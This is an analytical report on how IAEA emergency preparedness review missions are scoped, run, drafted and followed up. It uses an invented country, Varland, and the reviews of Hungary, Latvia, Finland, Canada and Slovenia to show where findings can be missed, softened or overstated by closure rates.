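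Suppose that an invented country, Varland, requests an EPREV. It has one nuclear power plant on the coast, a research reactor on a university campus in the capital, and a dozen hospitals with strong radiation sources. The plant is in Category I, the research reactor in Category II and the hospitals in Category III. Lost and stolen sources come under Category IV. No foreign plant is close enough for Category V to apply. Varland's terms of reference could look like this:

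| | Full version | Narrow version |
|---|---|---|
| Categories | I to IV | I only |
| Length and team | 12 days, 8 people | 8 days, 6 people |
| Sites | Power plant, county and national emergency centres, research reactor, two hospitals, a scrapyard | Power plant, county and national emergency centres, the hospital that would treat plant workers |
| Interviewees | Ministries, regulator, county, police, ambulance service, university, hospital staff, scrap dealers | Ministries, regulator, county, police, ambulance service, the hospital's emergency department |
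| Facility plans supplied | All selected facilities | Power plant only |
| Self-assessment | Categories I to IV | Categories I to IV |

Suppose Varland has six weaknesses. The next table shows which of them a review team could find under each version, though the team might still miss any of them.

| Weakness | Full | Narrow |
|---|---|---|
| The county has promised the same buses to two different evacuation plans | Yes | Yes |
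| Family doctors do not know the symptoms of radiation sickness | Yes | Yes |
| The research reactor's plan has no alarm level for a release that reaches the city | Yes | No |
| Radiotherapy staff do not know whom to call if a source disappears | Yes | No |
| Nobody has worked out where lost sources are likely to turn up | Yes | No |
| Power plant operators cannot follow their own procedure for restoring cooling | No | No |

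Because of the rule on the whole framework, the narrow version can find the problems with buses and doctors, both of which would matter in an accident at the plant. Neither version covers the operators' procedure, so Varland would need an OSART mission to find the fault in it.

The three weaknesses that only the full version could find resemble real ones in Hungary. Hungary also has one nuclear power plant, along with research reactors and medical and industrial radiation sources, and it asked for a full review in 2016. The emergency plan of the Budapest Research Reactor treated severe off-site consequences as improbable even if the core melted completely. But the plan also listed a broken cooling pipe as a possible accident. The review team thought this could lead to a meltdown and a release of radioactive iodine serious enough for the highest emergency class, which the plan did not include.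 A training reactor on a university campus had no dedicated alarm for evacuating the building immediately.

Staff at the National Institute of Oncology and the company Agroster did not clearly understand their roles under their own emergency plans. Several smaller facilities had not designated emergency workers in advance. The team also found no specific arrangements for identifying places where dangerous sources were likely to turn up. If Hungary had asked for a review of the Paks plant alone, the team would probably have missed most of this. The team might still have visited the institute, because Hungary relies on it to treat radiation injuries, but would have had little reason to ask about the institute's own emergency plan.

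These omissions matter. The caesium source that killed four people in Goiânia came from an abandoned clinic, and reviewers examining Brazil's nuclear power plant would have had no reason to look for it.

Varland's self-assessment still covers all four categories under the narrow terms. If the university rates its reactor low, the IAEA's coordinator can see this and argue for a wider review, but Varland has to agree to it. If the university rates its reactor high, nobody from outside will check the rating.

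The one advantage of the narrow version is that the team could examine the plant and the towns around it in more depth. It could spend most of its time there, instead of the three days it might spend in the full version, and might visit a village where the sirens have not worked for years. If other inspectors had recently examined the emergency arrangements at the hospitals and the research reactor, a narrow EPREV could be the better use of Varland's time.

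Whichever version Varland chooses, people may forget the scope when they repeat the result. The Canadian committee's presentation describes the review as covering power plants. A few slides later, it gives the team's verdict that Canada is "ready to respond to a nuclear emergency" without repeating that limit.

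## What the team does in the country and how it reaches findings

Once the team arrives, it has about five days to meet people and visit sites, and nearly as long to write a report and go through it with the host.

### A ten-day mission

The IAEA guidelines include a sample schedule for a ten-day mission, with a day of preparation before it starts.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The team takes its refresher training, compares first impressions and divides up the work |
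| 1 | Entrance meeting in the morning, then the first interviews and visits |
| 2–5 | Interviews and site visits by day, a team meeting and drafting in the evening |
| 6 | The team writes |
| 7 | The team finishes a preliminary draft and gives it to the host at 4 p.m. |
| 8 | The host sends written comments by noon, and the two sides discuss them in the afternoon |
| 9 | The team finalises the draft, and its leaders agree on the summary and press release with the host |
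| 10 | Exit meeting and sometimes a press conference |

This schedule works best if the mission starts on a Monday. The mission to Latvia, for example, ran from Monday 20 to Wednesday 29 October 2025. If it followed the sample schedule, the team spent one working week on interviews, wrote over the weekend and handed over its draft on Sunday afternoon, and the host had to comment by noon on Monday. That gives the host 20 hours to check a report in a foreign language with every organisation it mentions.

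At the entrance meeting, the team meets senior officials from all the main organisations. In the sample agenda it lasts 2 hours and 40 minutes, half of which goes to the host's presentations. Reviewers learn how the system is supposed to work, and officials further down see that their superiors support the review. But few people will say in front of colleagues from other ministries that their own part of the plan doesn't work.

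The team leader and the IAEA's coordinator may then decide, in consultation with the host's coordinator, to split the team up. The reviewers need to talk to the government, the regulator, the response organisations and the facilities' operators. Because the team is small and most requirements concern several organisations, different reviewers often ask different organisations about the same things. One may ask the health ministry who alerts the hospitals, while another asks a hospital who would alert it. If the answers differ, the team has probably found a problem that neither organisation knew about.

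The reviewers meet for up to an hour every evening to compare notes. They go through the main observations, agree in outline on possible findings and list anything still unclear or contradictory. Afterwards, each reviewer passes on any notes that belong in colleagues' sections of the report and then drafts their own. The IAEA's coordinator merges the drafts the next day and returns them with questions, and the team leader checks whether the evidence supports each proposed finding.

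Because reviewers write every night, they notice gaps in their evidence while they can still ask someone. But they also start forming conclusions after a day or two, and a busy reviewer may spend the rest of the week trying to confirm them. The IAEA also tells reviewers to include only information that supports a finding. This keeps the report short, but when it leaves out a topic, readers may be unable to tell whether the team examined that topic and was satisfied or hardly looked at it.

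### What documents, interviews and visits can show

Documents show what a country has decided to do and who is responsible. When a document hasn't been translated and an official has to explain it, the reviewer depends on that official to mention the awkward parts.

Interviews show whether people know what the documents require them to do. The IAEA wants these to be discussions and discourages prepared presentations. Reviewers work through the requirements that apply to the organisation, and can describe how other countries have dealt with a similar difficulty. They take notes but avoid recording because it can make people uncomfortable. Where possible, they hold interviews in one central place to save travel, but someone interviewed away from their desk can't show how the alarm system works or look up when staff last tested it.

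On a site visit, reviewers can check some of what they have heard. The sites are places with a role in an emergency, such as a command centre, a training facility or a point where staff check people for contamination. The IAEA does not count a visit to an organisation's administrative offices as a site visit. Reviewers can see whether the equipment exists and ask the people who use it to explain how they do so. They may also watch staff train or take measurements. However, the staff know the purpose of the visit beforehand, so they have time to fix problems, such as flat batteries, that reviewers might otherwise have found.

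All three methods are better at finding a gap than at proving that an arrangement works, so an EPREV finding is usually stronger evidence than the absence of one. If an evacuation plan includes no transport for a nursing home, a reviewer can discover the gap by reading the plan and asking the manager. But the plant and the county may both describe the same alarm procedure correctly without ever having carried it out together. Interviews also reveal little about how long a decision would take or how well staff would work on the second night of an emergency.

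### The rule on exercises

An exercise can show some of what is missing, because people have to do their jobs under time pressure. An observer can see whether the alarm reaches the county, how long officials take to order an evacuation, and whether two agencies give the public the same instructions.

The IAEA discourages exercises that the two sides did not agree on beforehand, though it accepts that an exercise may be a very effective way to see emergency organisations in action. It discourages them because an exercise takes a lot of work to organise when the review is already keeping many of the same officials busy, and because watching one properly may take more than one reviewer a large part of a day, which they could have spent on interviews and visits.

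The burden on the host is a better reason for leaving an exercise out of the review than the team's limited time. Eight people with four and a half days for fieldwork have 36 working days between them, so two reviewers watching an exercise for a full day would use about 6% of that time. But a national exercise can involve hundreds of people and months of planning. The host could schedule the review to coincide with a national or international exercise it already planned to join, but it would have to arrange this long in advance.

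Much smaller tests would also help. A reviewer could ask the duty officer at a plant to call the county's emergency number late in the evening and see who answers. The IAEA lists direct observation of drills among its review methods, so a team could do this if the host agreed. Witnessing the call would show whether the county would learn in time that it had to evacuate a town, though not whether it could carry out the evacuation.

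### Recommendations, suggestions and good practices

The team's observations go into the report, and the important ones become findings. The IAEA has a test for each of the three classes:

- A recommendation means that an arrangement is inconsistent with GSR Part 7. The question is whether it meets the intent of the requirement. The text says what a named organisation "should" do, and this has to be practicable.
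- A suggestion applies in two situations. The country may partly meet a requirement but fall short of the IAEA's safety guides, which explain how to apply the requirements. Or it may meet the requirement, but the reviewers see a way to make a tangible improvement. The text says what a named organisation "should consider" doing.
- A good practice goes beyond what the standards require and is better than what reviewers generally see elsewhere. It has to be worth showing to other countries as a model.

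Suppose a team visits Varland, the invented country with one nuclear power plant, and asks how the county would give people iodine tablets. The tablets fill the thyroid gland with harmless iodine so that it absorbs less of the radioactive kind, and they work best if people take them shortly before or soon after exposure begins. The county's arrangement could lead to any of the three findings, depending on its details.

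| What the team learns | Finding |
|---|---|
| The tablets are in a warehouse in the capital, four hours away, and nobody is responsible for delivering them | Recommendation: the county should ensure that people near the plant can take iodine tablets in time |
| Every home received tablets five years ago, and newcomers can collect them from the town hall, but few know this | Suggestion: the county should consider improving newcomers' access to the tablets |
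| The county sends tablets to everyone who registers a new address, and checks each year that a sample of households can find theirs | Good practice, if the reviewers agree that few other countries do this as well |

The first case clearly fails, because the tablets would arrive too late to help many people. But if the warehouse were an hour away and a driver were always on call, reviewers could reasonably disagree about whether the county met the intent of the requirement. The host will usually prefer a suggestion, since it implies a smaller failing and the county only has to consider a change.

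Whether something counts as a good practice depends partly on who is on the team. Reviewers from countries that already send tablets to newcomers may find Varland's system unremarkable, while others may find it new.

The IAEA forbids findings that prescribe a solution or a process for reaching one, so the recommendation in the table doesn't tell the county to send tablets to every home. The county could use schools or pharmacies instead, and it probably knows better than a visitor which of them people would go to. The rule also keeps responsibility with the host, which can't blame the IAEA if its chosen solution fails. But a host can pick the cheapest measure that fits the wording, and an official who wanted advice may get only a description of a problem they already knew about. Reviewers can make up for this in interviews, where they are allowed to explain what has worked elsewhere.

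### How the host takes part in the drafting

The host can follow the findings as they develop, because the IAEA guidelines say its coordinator may observe the team's evening meetings. An appendix lists attendance among the coordinator's duties. Reviewers discuss possible recommendations and suggestions with the people they interview, because the IAEA prefers to get their agreement early. The agency considers a major disagreement very unlikely by the time the host receives the preliminary draft. If a fundamental disagreement arises, the team leader decides how to proceed.

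The strongest reason for involving the host is accuracy. A team that spends a week in an unfamiliar country will make mistakes, and a report with an obvious error is easy to dismiss. For example, a reviewer might conclude that Varland has not chosen a hospital for contaminated patients, when the health ministry did so in a regulation that nobody translated. Someone from the ministry can correct this in a minute.

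Involvement may also make officials more willing to act, because an official who has argued about a finding and accepted it will have more trouble claiming later that the foreign reviewers misunderstood. The IAEA shows its drafts to the country under review, which is not unusual. According to the European Commission's *UCPM Peer Review Programme*, civil protection authorities can comment on reports about their own countries or regions while reviewers are drafting them.

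The danger is that the findings get softer along the way. A recommendation can become a suggestion, a clear sentence can become vague, or a point can disappear. This needn't involve bad faith, because reviewers have spent a week with helpful, open people and may meet them again when their own country hosts a review.

The coordinator's presence in the evenings is also a problem, because reviewers may hesitate to say that a senior official seemed evasive, and junior officials may hesitate to criticise the plan if the coordinator will hear about it that night. The reviewers can talk privately at their hotel, but the junior officials can't avoid the coordinator this way.

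The public sees at most the final report, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much teams soften their findings. The IAEA could find out by recording how many proposed findings a team drops or downgrades after showing them to the host, and why. Many of those changes would be legitimate corrections, but often turning recommendations into suggestions without new evidence would suggest softening.

The host must be able to correct facts, but it does not need to agree with the team's conclusions. The guidelines give the team leader the final decision on the outcome and require the report to document the basis for each recommendation and suggestion. A firm leader can therefore accept every factual correction and still keep a recommendation the host dislikes. This depends a lot on the leader, because a host that has paid for part of the mission and invited the press to its final morning has some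 influence.

The IAEA does not add or remove findings after the team leader presents them at the exit meeting. It still edits the report and sends it to the host within four weeks. The host then has four weeks to comment, and the IAEA delivers the final version within another four. Because the findings are fixed before this exchange, a minister who first reads the report after the team has left cannot have any removed. But this also concentrates any pressure on the team in the last few days of the mission, and prevents the team from adding a weakness that a reviewer notices after the exit meeting.

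The host also sees the press release before publication. The main text of the guidelines says that the IAEA alone writes the release and the host may comment on it, while the sample terms of reference call for a joint release. In both cases, the host can influence the first account of the mission that the public receives.

### Latvia, October 2025

Latvia has radiation sources but no power reactors, and it stores radioactive waste 30 kilometres from Riga. Genaro Rodrigo Salinas Mariaca of the nuclear regulator in the United Arab Emirates led the team, and the Radiation Safety Centre of Latvia's State Environmental Service hosted it. The centre had hosted the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Follow-Up Mission to the Republic of Latvia* a year earlier, and that mission also covered emergency preparedness.

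According to Nuclear Engineering International, the team interviewed the ministries responsible for energy and agriculture, the ambulance and fire services, the food and weather agencies, a food safety institute and a university hospital. *Latvia Not Prepared for Nuclear Catastrophe* (2025), from the local news site BB.LV, also lists the national Crisis Management Centre. Neither list includes the police, border guards or a municipality, all of which could matter if someone stole a radioactive source or found one in a scrapyard. The lists may be incomplete, and neither article names any sites the team inspected beyond the organisations it interviewed.

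The team praised the Radiation Safety Centre's determination, the government's work on channels for warning the public, and its plans for psychological counselling. It also had a long list of improvements. It advised Latvia to:

- bring its regulations and hazard assessments into line with international standards
- set up a national coordinating mechanism and give the recently created Crisis Management Centre a place in the national system
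- adopt criteria for protective action and dose guidance for emergency workers, and provide for helpers whom nobody designated in advance
- arrange to monitor food and the environment, and decide how to end an emergency and analyse it afterwards

The accounts of staffing differ in tone. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the team "emphasized the importance" of having enough qualified personnel and praised the centre's work "despite ongoing staff-related constraints". A reader could easily take the remark about personnel as general advice. But BB.LV, citing the State Environmental Service, reported that Latvia has a shortage of qualified specialists, at the centre and elsewhere, who could respond effectively in an emergency. BB.LV's headline overstates the finding, though, because the team did not conclude that the whole country was unprepared.

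The host already knew some of what the team advised. World Nuclear News' *Latvia’s nuclear emergency preparedness reviewed by IAEA* reported that, before the team arrived, the centre had drafted a regulation to replace rules from 2003. The centre said it would use the recommendations to improve the draft.

### Finland, August and September 2026

Finland has five power reactors at two sites, Loviisa and Olkiluoto, as well as the world's first deep repository for used nuclear fuel. The ten-day mission to Finland ended on 2 September 2026. Olivier Isnard's team included experts from Argentina, Austria, Canada, France, the Netherlands, Slovenia and South Africa.

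The reviewers interviewed the main government authorities, the national and regional police and rescue services, and local authorities. They also visited food safety laboratories, Helsinki's rescue department, a civil defence shelter and the Satasairaala hospital's training centre for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear emergencies. World Nuclear News reported that the team visited both nuclear power plants. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the team visited Olkiluoto but only reviewed the off-site arrangements for Loviisa, so it is unclear whether the reviewers entered the Loviisa plant. Neither outlet mentions an exercise.

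The team praised the hospital's plan for training staff to treat contaminated patients. It also praised a national mechanism in which authorities, companies and voluntary organisations work together to keep critical services running in a crisis. But it called for a national coordinating mechanism and a national plan for radiation emergencies. It advised Finland to legislate for decontamination waste, expand its laboratory capacity, and improve how it protects the public and emergency workers, communicates with the public and uses foreign assistance.

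STUK, the Finnish regulator, had raised two of these problems itself. Its *Lausunto* (2026), a statement of 27 February on a proposed emergency powers law, pointed out that existing law did not make clear who coordinates the later phase of a serious radiation emergency. STUK also warned that cleaning up after a severe accident would produce huge amounts of slightly radioactive waste, which existing arrangements could not handle. The Fukushima accident had shown how difficult such waste could be to manage.

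The advice on coordination was not new either. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to Finland*, which covers a mission in October 2022, had already advised the government to strengthen coordination between organisations in emergency preparedness and response. The EPREV team therefore seems to have confirmed a known weakness. It may have reached the same conclusion independently, or its hosts may have pointed it towards a problem they wanted the government to fix.

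Outsiders sometimes find things the host has missed. In World Nuclear News' *IAEA team completes Finnish regulatory review*, the hosts of the 2022 mission said they had prepared very carefully and the team still found more to improve. They concluded that a country may have "blind spots" that it cannot identify by itself. The public accounts of the 2026 mission don't show which of its findings, if any, surprised Finland.

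### The same advice for both countries

The review team advised Latvia "to implement a national coordinating mechanism in all emergency response organisations". Finland's team advised it to strengthen coordination at the preparedness stage "by establishing a National Coordinating Mechanism", and during the response by developing a national plan. The teams were largely repeating GSR Part 7, which requires governments to establish a national coordinating mechanism for the preparedness stage, rather than breaking the rule against prescribing solutions. Each country can still decide whether to create a new committee or give the job to an existing body.

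The shared phrase therefore shows that both teams found a gap under the same part of the standard, but the two countries' problems differ. Latvia has to fit a new crisis centre into its system and is short of specialists. Finland has experienced organisations and a lot of equipment, but its regulator was unsure who would coordinate them after the first phase of an emergency. A Finnish expert served on the team that advised Latvia, ten months before Finland received similar advice.

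Reviews also repeatedly raise radioactive waste and how to end an emergency. Canada's 2019 review called for clearer responsibilities for off-site radioactive waste and for criteria and procedures for ending a nuclear emergency, according to the Government of Canada's *Intergovernmental forum concludes that Canada is well prepared to respond* (2020). Finland later received advice on waste and Latvia on ending an emergency. These topics may recur because they are hard problems that many governments put off, since they arise only after the most urgent work is over. But GSR Part 7 also has a requirement on each, so any team that works through the list will ask about them. A weakness that the standard doesn't mention is less likely to recur in the reports, however common it is.

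Press releases also make it hard to tell how serious a finding is. In its release on the Canadian mission, the IAEA listed "suggestions" but wrote that the government "should" do each of them, which is the wording for a recommendation. It also labeled the Latvian list as suggestions, while it called the Finnish items areas for improvement. Readers can't conclude from these labels that Latvia fully met the requirements or that Finland didn't.

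Counting the items would not help either. The Finnish advice on coordination puts a mechanism and a plan in one item, which another team could have split into two. In a report on an IRRS mission, the IAEA (2026) warns that the number of findings does not measure the state of a country's safety infrastructure, and that readers should not compare such numbers between countries.

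## How host states respond

The host comments on a draft and receives the final report about twelve weeks after the team leaves. The host largely decides what happens next, because the IAEA cannot order it to act on the findings.

### From the final report to the follow-up mission

The IAEA guidelines set out this timetable for the steps after the final report:

| Step | When |
|---|---|

| The host sends its action plan | Within 2 months of receiving the final report |
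| The host reports on its progress | Once a year |
| The host receives a follow-up mission | 2–4 years after the main mission |

The action plan covers every recommendation and suggestion. For each one, it typically lists what the host will do, by when, which organisation is responsible, and what evidence will show the work is finished, such as a revised emergency plan or the evaluation of an exercise. The host wrote a first draft before the mission, which makes it easier to finish the plan in two months.

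The IAEA receives the action plan for information only. A host can respond to a recommendation by promising to study the matter, and the agency has no formal way to send the plan back.

A host can skip any of its steps without penalty. In one place the guidelines call for a progress report at least once a year, but in another they only suggest it. In the sample terms of reference, the host agrees to request a follow-up mission, but nothing happens if it never does. The host can also delay the final report by commenting late on the draft, because the IAEA finishes the report only after the comments arrive. The guidelines set no date after which the agency goes ahead without them.

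Many hosts seem to skip the follow-up. The newest part of the IAEA's list of EPREV missions covers June 2015 to June 2023. Seven countries on it hosted a full review before 2020: Nigeria, Jamaica, Hungary, Indonesia, Belarus, Cuba and Canada. Only Hungary and Canada had a follow-up by June 2023, although the four-year limit had passed for all seven. The agency's annual safety reports for the following two years mention no EPREV follow-ups. The missing follow-up in Belarus is probably the most important, because the country's first power reactor started up in 2020, after the review. The list has gaps, so it may omit a follow-up or two.

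A country that has made little progress on its action plan also has a legitimate reason to wait, because the host and the IAEA schedule the follow-up based on that progress. This avoids premature visits, but it means that follow-up teams mostly visit countries that have acted on their plans. High closure rates among those countries are therefore not good evidence about the rest.

Finland's mission ended on 2 September 2026, so under the standard timetable its action plan is due in late January 2027 and its follow-up between 2028 and 2030.

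### Publication

The report first goes only to the authorities concerned, its contributors and the responsible IAEA staff. Ninety days after submitting the final version, the agency puts the full report on its website unless the host objects in writing. The host can withhold all or part of the report, but the agency encourages hosts to publish it themselves.

Reports used to be private by default. Under the rule in the IAEA's *Peer Review Service*, a web page that lists missions up to 2010, outsiders could see a report only if the reviewed country approved. Reports now become public unless the government asks in writing to keep them private, which may be awkward if its own regulator wants to publish.

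The same page lists an EPREV mission to Russia in 2007, but the United States, France, China and Japan do not appear to have hosted one.

The IAEA has carried out somewhat more than 50 emergency preparedness review missions, and at least 17 of the reports are public, probably more. All twelve missions in the newest part of the agency's list have a report to download, including those to Belarus and Cuba. Older entries in its calendar link to five more reports, on Belarus in 2010, Armenia and Lithuania in 2012, and Tajikistan and Tanzania in 2014.

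Four missions in the calendar have no report attached: Qatar in 2010, Georgia and Pakistan in 2011, and South Africa in 2014. Pakistan and South Africa both had nuclear power plants at the time. The IAEA gives no reason for the missing links, so they are not evidence that these governments refused to publish. A government may have objected or never answered a request for approval, or the agency may not have uploaded the file. No state is publicly known to have used its right to object under the current rule.

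The calendar's EPREV list also omits Slovenia's first mission, in 2017, although it includes the report on the follow-up. Even a report with a download link may be incomplete, since the host may have asked the agency to remove passages.

Publication can also take longer than the standard timetable. Canada's mission ended on 13 June 2019. Under that timetable, the final report would have arrived in early September and gone online in early December. The Government of Canada announced its publication on 19 February 2020, about eleven weeks late. The delay did little harm in Canada, where the government also published a reply to each finding. In a country with a serious gap in its emergency preparedness, people living near a plant could wait eight months to read about it.

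### How a follow-up team closes findings

A follow-up mission normally lasts at least five days and has a smaller team than the original mission, including as many of its reviewers as possible. These reviewers already know the country and what they meant by each finding. They may also be inclined to see progress, because a finding that led to nothing reflects slightly badly on them.

The host updates its self-assessment and supplies documents to support the status of each finding. The team goes through the findings one by one, and the guidelines give it four possible verdicts:

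- **Open:** the host has not made enough progress towards meeting the standards.
- **Closed on the basis of completed actions:** the host now meets the standards.
- **Closed on the basis of progress made and confidence in effective completion:** the work is unfinished, but the team is satisfied that the host will meet the standards "in the near future" if it keeps going.
- **Closed because it is no longer relevant:** the finding no longer applies, for example because the country's circumstances or the standards have changed.

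The third verdict is useful because a new regulation can take years to pass through a parliament, and it would be harsh to judge a government with a bill halfway through the same as one that has done nothing. However, the verdict depends on a condition that nobody has to check. The guidelines do not provide for a second follow-up or define "the near future", so the finding stays closed even if the finance ministry cancels the project a year later.

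The fourth verdict may become more common after the IAEA replaces GSR Part 7, which it expects to do in 2030. Some findings from reviews under the 2015 text could then lapse even if the country had not acted on them.

The team does not have to visit any sites unless a visit is needed to check that an improvement is adequate. This is reasonable if the finding concerned a missing regulation, since the reviewers can read the new one, but riskier if the finding concerned equipment or what staff know.

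A follow-up also keeps the scope of the original mission. Reviewers may raise new problems within that scope, though this is not their main task. If Varland, the invented country from earlier, chose the narrow review of its power plant, the follow-up team would not look at its research reactor or lost radiation sources either. Varland could therefore keep those weaknesses from outside review for as long as it liked.

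### Why 90% closed can mean 60% done

Suppose that Varland's review produced 20 recommendations and suggestions, and a follow-up team returns three years later.

| Verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Closed on completed actions | 12 | 60% |
| Closed on progress and confidence | 5 | 25% |
| Closed as no longer relevant | 1 | 5% |
| Open | 2 | 10% |

Varland can truthfully announce that the team closed 18 of its 20 findings (90%), even though the team judged the work complete for only 12 (60%).

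The five in the middle might include a finding about sirens, where the county has signed a contract for new ones but the supplier has not yet delivered them. The share of completed findings will rise from 60% to 85% if Varland finishes all five and stay at 60% if it abandons them, but the official closure rate will be 90% either way. The finding that is no longer relevant might concern an old hospital irradiator that Varland has since removed. Leaving that finding out of the calculation is fair and gives 12 completed out of 19, or 63%.

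The percentages also weight every finding equally. One of the two open findings might be that the county has promised the same buses to two evacuation plans, while several of the closed ones concerned the wording of a leaflet. Judging what Varland has achieved therefore requires the text of each finding and the verdict on it.

### Three countries compared

Canada, Hungary and Slovenia have all completed the process.

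| | Canada | Hungary | Slovenia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main mission | June 2019 | June 2016 | 2017 |
| Scope | Nuclear power plants | Full | Full |
| Follow-up | June 2023 | July 2022 | October 2022 |
| Interval | 4 years | 6 years | About 5 years |
| Result as announced | All 12 findings closed | Recommendations "addressed" | About 90% of the action plan implemented |

All three follow-ups came after the normal four-year limit, although Canada missed it by only two weeks. The Covid-19 pandemic probably explains much of the delay, since it kept the same officials busy and made travel difficult. The announced results use three different measures, so they do not show which country did best.

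### Canada

The team gave Canada six recommendations, six suggestions and five good practices. According to the IAEA, Canada already knew about most of the weaknesses from its self-assessment and was working on several of them. It would have fixed some of them without a review.

In *Canada's response*, the Government of Canada answered each finding in turn. It openly rejected none, but its promises vary in strength. It committed to writing detailed arrangements for ending an emergency, including criteria and procedures for deciding when to do so. It also promised to set up two working groups with the provinces and territories, one on monitoring radiation in the environment and one on radioactive waste outside the plant.

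Three of the replies commit the government to little more than consideration:

- The team had recommended including the security threat assessment in the hazard assessment. The nuclear regulator and the plant operators would "consider" the threat assessments and pass on any implications, and governments would update their hazard assessments and plans "as necessary".
- Ontario would review its medical arrangements and consider the suggestion about staff trained to treat radiation injuries.
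- The team suggested that the government consider continuing a review of how it governs emergency preparedness. The government would consider strengthening its nuclear plans in light of that review.

The second and third replies are hard to fault, because with a suggestion the team asks the host only to consider something. In the first, the government committed to less than the team recommended. Oddly, it made a firmer commitment in response to a related suggestion. The team had asked it only to consider revising its arrangements for emergencies that begin with an attack or sabotage, and it promised to revise them and test them in exercises.

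Two of the six suggestions asked Canada to consider continuing work it was already doing, namely the governance review and a strategy for getting senior officials to take part in exercises. Findings like these are easy to close, but each adds as much to the total as a recommendation to build a national monitoring strategy.

The published reply gives no target dates for individual actions and leaves the responsible organisations to track their own progress, so the public could not use it to tell whether the work was late.

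Canada requested its follow-up in 2022. Five foreign experts and an IAEA staff member came to Ottawa in June 2023 and closed all twelve findings. The Government of Canada's *International Atomic Energy Agency Emergency Preparedness Review Mission to Canada* lists all three grounds for closure but not how many findings were closed on each, so readers cannot tell whether Canada completed most of the twelve actions or only a few.

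Some of the work was unfinished. Canada was still developing a software tool for making the best use of its radiation monitoring equipment, and the IAEA team encouraged it to get more organisations to complete the tool's questionnaires. The team also wanted all organisations to distinguish more clearly between ending their own response and ending the emergency as a whole. It had just closed recommendations on both subjects. The team may have done so because it was confident that the work would be finished, or because it decided that the remaining work went beyond what the standard requires.

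Canada also hosted an IRRS mission in 2019, which made 20 recommendations and suggestions about the country's nuclear regulation. According to the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's *2024 IRRS follow-up mission report*, reviewers had closed 12 of them by June 2024. Canada therefore had all its EPREV findings closed after four years, but only 60% of its IRRS findings after five. The IRRS findings may have been harder to address, or the EPREV team may have been more generous. The totals don't show which, but IAEA reviewers evidently do not close all of Canada's findings automatically.

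The written follow-up report has already been useful for checking an official claim. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission deleted two points about the EPREV follow-up from a national report on spent fuel and radioactive waste because the mission's final report did not contain them. The correction was minor and did not affect the national report's conclusions, but nobody could have made it if the follow-up had produced only a press release.

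### Hungary

Chris Dijkens, a former Dutch enforcement official, led both missions to Hungary. In 2022 he said the country had "addressed the recommendations" from 2016. This wording is not one of the IAEA's four verdicts, and the account in Nuclear Engineering International does not include how many findings the team closed or left open.

It does describe several changes. Hungary had introduced annual and long-term training programmes for emergency workers and published a strategy for protecting people in a nuclear or radiological emergency. It had also tightened its requirements for operators, who must be ready to limit the consequences of an emergency at their sites.

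The follow-up team visited some of the places that had caused concern, including Agroster, the irradiation company where staff had been unsure of their emergency roles, and a backup emergency centre just outside the Paks nuclear power plant. The team probably went to the centre to check whether Hungary had improved the building's protection from radiation. Visiting the sites was better than relying on documents, but the public accounts do not mention what the reviewers concluded at either one.

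Two of the problems from 2016 clearly remained. Six years after the first team called for more training of medical staff, the follow-up team advised Hungary to make general practitioners more aware of the symptoms of acute radiation exposure. Hungary may have trained hospital staff but not yet reached family doctors, which would still be real progress. But a patient who has unknowingly handled a lost radioactive source may well go to a family doctor first.

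The other problem was alignment with the IAEA's standards. In 2016 the team wanted Hungary to keep bringing its arrangements into line with GSR Part 7, which was then new. In 2022 Hungary still had to finish analysing its national emergency plan and assessing whether the plan met the standards.

The follow-up team also called for better national coordination to ensure that first responders have radiation detectors. A fire crew without one could enter a contaminated building without knowing it. The team found this basic gap at the end of a six-year process, and another part of government would probably have to buy the detectors.

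### Slovenia

Slovenia has one power reactor, at Krško, and hosted a full review in 2017. The review's main public criticism was that Slovenia's response organisations needed to coordinate better so that their plans fitted together. By the follow-up in October 2022, Slovenia had addressed this by revising its national emergency response plan with all the relevant organisations. It had also brought its protection strategy close to the IAEA's standards, improved its radiation monitoring programme, and further developed its training and exercises.

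Fourteen response organisations took part in the follow-up. According to World Nuclear News' *IAEA review praises Slovenia progress on emergency preparedness* (2022), team leader David Nodwell praised the "tremendous amount of work done", much of it during the pandemic. He had been director of emergency management at a government office in Ontario, one of the two provinces the IAEA reviewed in 2019. Peer review should work this way, with people who know what it is like to receive findings helping to judge how others have handled theirs. It also means the experts are judging a fairly small group of colleagues.

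The Government of Slovenia's *Report of the EPREV follow-up mission on preparedness and response* (2023) records that the reviewers estimated Slovenia had implemented as much as 90% of its action plan. This is a different measure from Varland's 90%. An action plan can contain several actions for one finding, so a country could complete 90% of its actions and still have many findings open if each lacked its last step. It could also have every finding closed if the team was confident that the remaining 10% would be completed. The estimate does at least measure work done, which a closure rate does not.

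The nuclear regulator also submitted the report to the full government, which formally took note of it in March 2023. This brought the report to the ministers responsible for hospitals, police and budgets, although it did not commit the government to finishing the remaining work.

In all three countries, the publicly reported changes are mostly plans, strategies, guidance, working groups and training. Hungary's tighter requirements for operators are the clearest change to binding rules. Far fewer of the reported changes involve new equipment, and the two clearest examples, Canada's software and Hungary's detectors, were both unfinished at the follow-up. This may be partly because reviewers often ask for clearer responsibilities or missing procedures. It may also be because the agencies that host these reviews can rewrite a plan themselves but have to persuade someone else to pay for equipment.

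## Whether reviews reveal how a country will perform

A closed finding shows that a country has changed a plan, a rule or a training course, but not whether it would now evacuate people any sooner. Comparing how reviewed and unreviewed countries respond to real emergencies would test this directly, but large releases of radiation are so rare that there is almost nothing to compare. The remaining evidence comes from the IAEA's indicators for its own missions, a few real events, exercises, and similar reviews in public health, which COVID-19 tested worldwide at once.

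### How the IAEA measures its own missions

The IAEA uses eleven indicators to judge whether an EPREV mission was effective and efficient. An appendix to the IAEA guidelines gives a target for each one.

| Indicator | Target |
|---|---|
| Quality of the host's documents | Complete, with the main information the team needs |
| Overlap between the self-assessment and the final report | The host had identified 75% of the problems behind the recommendations |
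| Overlap between first impressions and the final report | 50% of priority issues |
| Time to read the documents | 45 days |
| Experience of the team | Half have worked on audits or evaluations, at least one knows EPREV, and one is new to it |
| Feedback from the host | All participants find the mission effective and objective and its findings justified |
| Feedback from the team | All members are positive |
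| Time to the final report | 12 weeks |
| Time to the action plan | 2 months |
| Implementation of the action plan | 100% of actions before the follow-up mission |
| Repeated recommendations and suggestions | None |

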